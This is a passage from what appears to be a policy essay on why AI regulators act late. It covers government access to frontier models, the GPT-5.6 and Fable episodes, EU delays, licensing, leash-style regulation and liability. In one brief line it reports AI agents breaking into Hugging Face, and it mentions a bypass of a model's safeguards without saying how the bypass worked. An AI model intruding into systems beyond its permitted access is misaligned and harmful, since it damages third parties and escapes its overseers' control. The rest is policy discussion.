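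OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is a better example of early action. On 26 June, OpenAI released the model only to a limited group, at the government's request. *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government individually approved about 20 partners, that CAISI ran further tests, and that OpenAI sent experts to Washington to answer questions. The administration agreed to a wide release on 8 July. OpenAI said it didn't think this kind of process should become the long-term default.

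Three days later, OpenAI's agents began breaking into Hugging Face. Most of them ran on the unreleased research model, so even a perfect examination of GPT-5.6 would not have covered them. The executive order's 30 days are counted back from a planned release, so a company might never offer the government a model that it uses only internally.

| Case | When officials acted | Known access | What is unknown |
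|---|---|---|---|
| China's registration | Before public launch | Outputs, test results, explanations of training data | How often officials go further or refuse |
| AISI's tests | Before release, by consent | Versions with weaker safeguards, details of the safeguards | What each developer withholds |
| US framework | Up to 30 days before release to partners | "Access" to the model | Nearly everything, including which models are covered |
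| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Three days after release | Safeguard tests before launch and during the suspension | The government's own reasoning |
| GPT-5.6 | During a limited first release | Further CAISI tests, talks with OpenAI's experts | What CAISI tested and what counted as a pass |

### Did legislators simply prefer light rules?

If politics explains late enforcement, we would expect governments to act earlier when their priorities change, even without better access to the models. That is almost exactly what happened in Washington. The Trump administration had cancelled Biden-era requirements and argued that heavy rules would slow innovation. In April 2026 Anthropic announced the first Mythos model and its hacking abilities, and by July officials were approving individual users of a commercial product. No new law had given them better access, so they relied on requests, which companies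 had good reason to accept after watching the recall of Fable.

The administration denies that it licenses models. The order rules out mandatory licensing, and a White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve private companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). But the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* and the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) both describe the result as licensing in practice, though the two groups are on opposite sides of American politics. The export controls did require a licence. The commerce secretary said that one was "no longer required" in an announcement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

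The recall may also have had a political motive. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon over military uses of its models, and Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the government wanted to hurt a company it disliked. The Center for American Progress allows that the action may have been legitimate. Outsiders can't settle the question while the government keeps its reasons secret.

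California's history also suggests that late enforcement is chosen. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, warning that it could hold back innovation. The bill would have made developers of the largest models adopt safety plans before training and undergo outside audits. When the state then passed the lighter SB 53, its legislators could have demanded access to models but decided against it.

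### The European delays

The EU's record is more mixed. The AI Act itself delayed enforcement against providers of general-purpose models until a year after their duties began. Its high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026 to uses such as lending and in August 2027 to AI in regulated products. The Digital Omnibus delayed these dates by 16 and 12 months, to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

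One practical reason for the delay was that European standards bodies had missed their deadline for the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply. The Commission's original proposal tied the new dates to when those standards were ready. There was also political pressure. In July 2025 the heads of more than forty European companies asked for a two-year pause, and the Commission presented the delay as part of a drive to simplify rules and help European firms compete.

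Limited access to models explains very little of this delay. The EU postponed several duties, including one to keep logs, which can take effect without regulators having access to model weights. Investigators will have fewer records until at least the end of 2027 because legislators chose to wait. Late rules are therefore one reason regulators have limited information about AI systems.

### Staff and skill

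If late enforcement comes from a shortage of staff, we would expect regulators to neglect even the breaches they could easily see. New York City's enforcement of its hiring law fits this well, since the city missed most of the potential violations that state auditors found at the same companies. *Regulatory Enforcement* (2024), by NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, reported that experts thought regulators' tools and capacities had fallen behind AI, although it also listed the opacity of the systems as a cause.

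The Commission put the AI Office's staff at more than 125 in 2025. That figure includes people who promote European AI and fund research, so only some of them work on enforcement. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, cite several scholars who consider the Office under-resourced for the amount of evidence the Act requires. In the United States, the FTC's chairman told Congress in May 2025 that the agency had shrunk from about 1,315 people to 1,221 within the fiscal year, and that he was aiming for about 1,100. Those people also handle mergers, fraud and privacy for most of the American economy. The cuts were a political decision, so the staffing explanation can't be fully separated from the political one.

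How much the staff shortage matters depends on how many systems the regulator has to examine. Suppose the AI Office had 30 people who could evaluate a model, and each evaluation took five of them three months. They could do 24 a year, which would probably cover the most powerful new models, but they could do almost nothing about thousands of lending, hiring and medical systems. The shortage therefore explains weak enforcement against ordinary AI products better than it explains why the Commission hadn't evaluated any frontier models by early December.

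Regulators may be shorter of technical skill than of staff. OpenAI's experts had to come to Washington, and Anthropic has promised to lend the government engineers and computing power for its tests. This help is worth accepting, but an agency that needs a company's engineers to understand the company's model will find it hard to contradict them.

### No agreed idea of a safe model

If the problem is a missing standard, we would expect even regulators with excellent access to hesitate or act unpredictably. The dispute over Fable is a good example. The government and Anthropic could both examine the model and the reported bypass. Anthropic thought the bypass was trivial because weaker models could do the same thing, but the government thought it justified taking a product away from hundreds of millions of people. More access to the weights wouldn't have resolved the disagreement, which was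 about how much a small weakness in the safeguards matters.

Anthropic said governments have no agreed standard for when to act on such a bypass. It is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores each bypass on how much it adds to an attacker's abilities, how many kinds of attack it helps, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. A scale like this would make decisions more consistent, but the companies are writing it, and someone still has to decide which score justifies a recall.

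The American order sets a threshold for which models are powerful enough to be covered, but it gives testers no standard for judging whether a model is safe. China has a definite pass mark and applies it before release. Having one makes early checks much easier, even if other governments disagree with China's idea of an acceptable answer. Of the four rival explanations, the lack of such a standard seems to best explain why the governments that *do* examine frontier models find it so hard to turn what they learn into a rule.

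### Technology that outruns the rules

If the last rival explanation is right, regulators will be late with new technology and roughly on time with old. The EU AI Act supports the first half of that prediction. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations. Enforcement of those rules began more than five years after the proposal. But Anthropic replaced Fable's disputed safeguard in about two weeks, so a law that specified the old safeguard would soon have been out of date.

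The second half of the prediction fits the evidence poorly. Software that sorts job applicants and scores borrowers is decades old, and enforcement against it is also late. Government can also act quickly. Washington went from the announcement of Mythos to an executive order in about two months, and to a recall ten days after that. Just Security points out that mandatory licensing would have needed either an existing statute, which the order doesn't invoke, or a new law from Congress. To move this fast, the administration instead relied on secret terms and on companies' fear of what it might do next, an approach that Axios' *AI+ Government* called a "shadow AI policy".

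Officials' limited view of AI systems still accounts for some things that no rival explanation does. It explains why thousands of hours of testing missed something that Amazon's researchers found, and why the government could clear GPT-5.6 without anyone learning much about the research model beside it. In both cases, officials wanted to act early and had the companies' help. Where nobody in power wanted to act early, better access would have had little effect.

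### What licensing would need

Supporters of licensing would require developers to get permission before releasing a model. Anthropic supports letting the government block unsafe releases under a law with a transparent and fair process. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure and court review. This emergency power would fall short of full licensing, but it raises similar problems.

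The case for licensing is strongest where a single failure could be catastrophic. AEI, a free-market think tank, objects that standards should grow out of experience and that licences would protect established companies from newcomers. The James Madison Institute says that China's registration process has become a government veto over what AI products may output, and fears that an American president with the same power could extract concessions from developers. The secrecy around GPT-5.6 gives this fear some support.

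Licensing would require regulators to have the most information, and to decide before there is any evidence from real use. They would need the finished model and its safeguards, versions without safeguards to measure its full abilities, and some proof that customers later receive the model they approved. They would also need to know about models that developers use internally, or a developer could use a dangerous one for months without applying for a license.

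### Leashes and paper compliance

Cary Coglianese and Colton Crum argued in *Leashes, Not Guardrails* (2025) that AI is too varied and changes too fast for fixed rules about what it may do. They compare such rules to guardrails along a road, whereas a leash lets a dog explore while somebody keeps hold of it. The legal equivalent of a leash is management-based regulation, which requires each company to identify its own risks, plan how to control them, monitor the results and revise the plan. Food safety regulators already work this way, and SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for powerful models take much of the same approach.

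This approach deals well with fast change and with the missing standard, because the company writes its own. For the same reason, it can produce excellent documents and little safety. Burnat and Davidson's model shows how. Without precautions, a system causes harm with probability θ. The provider can reduce this by e, at a cost of ke²/2. If harm happens, it expects a penalty proportional to F, to the chance p that evidence emerges through its own records or its customers' monitoring, and to the extra exposure Δ created by independent audits. If p stays fixed, the provider does best by choosing

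e = F(p + Δ) / k

up to a maximum of θ. The provider has a strong influence on p, because it decides how much of its system others can examine. It will produce the documents that buyers and regulators require and stop there.

Business customers could raise p by watching the system closely, but they have less reason to when switching providers is expensive. In the paper's worked example, with θ = 0.6 and no independent audits, the chance of harm is 0.37 when switching is expensive. Cheaper switching lowers it to 0.27, and adding strong independent audits brings it to zero. Burnat and Davidson chose these numbers to illustrate the mechanism, so the exact values mean little. But Δ plausibly matters, because it is the only source of evidence in the formula that the company doesn't control.

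Regulating by leash therefore requires less access to models than licensing does, but much more access to companies. Inspectors would have to read the company's risk plan, compare it with logs and internal messages, and talk to the staff responsible for following it. They would examine a model's internals only if they found discrepancies. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research group, says that voluntary company reports have proved insufficient, and wants mandatory incident reports, powers to investigate, and more visibility into internal use. Without something like these measures, a regulator can't tell whether its oversight is constraining the company.

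### How far liability could do the work

A third group would rely mainly on lawsuits. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil, for example, proposed in 2024 that courts hold developers strictly liable (liable without proof of carelessness) for certain AI harms and award punitive damages for risks too large to compensate. Companies would choose their own precautions, as Sarel recommends, and regulators wouldn't have to decide in advance what a safe model is.

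Burnat and Davidson find that a penalty tied to the harm itself keeps working when p is low, because the provider can't escape it by keeping poor records. But the model assumes that somebody knows the harm happened and which system caused it. That is true of a car crash, but seldom of biased loan advice.

Liability does not require access to a system before release, but after harm occurs, victims need nearly all the evidence that a regulator's investigators would. The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive would have helped victims by allowing courts to order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, to presume that a company's fault had caused the harm. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

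The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold after 9 December 2026, makes it easier for some victims to prove their case. It treats software as a product, lets courts order disclosure, and allows them to presume a defect if the company refuses or if the technical evidence would be excessively hard for the victim to obtain. But it covers only injury, damaged property and lost data, not discrimination or purely financial loss. A customer steered towards an expensive loan by a chatbot would have to sue under another law and find the evidence herself.
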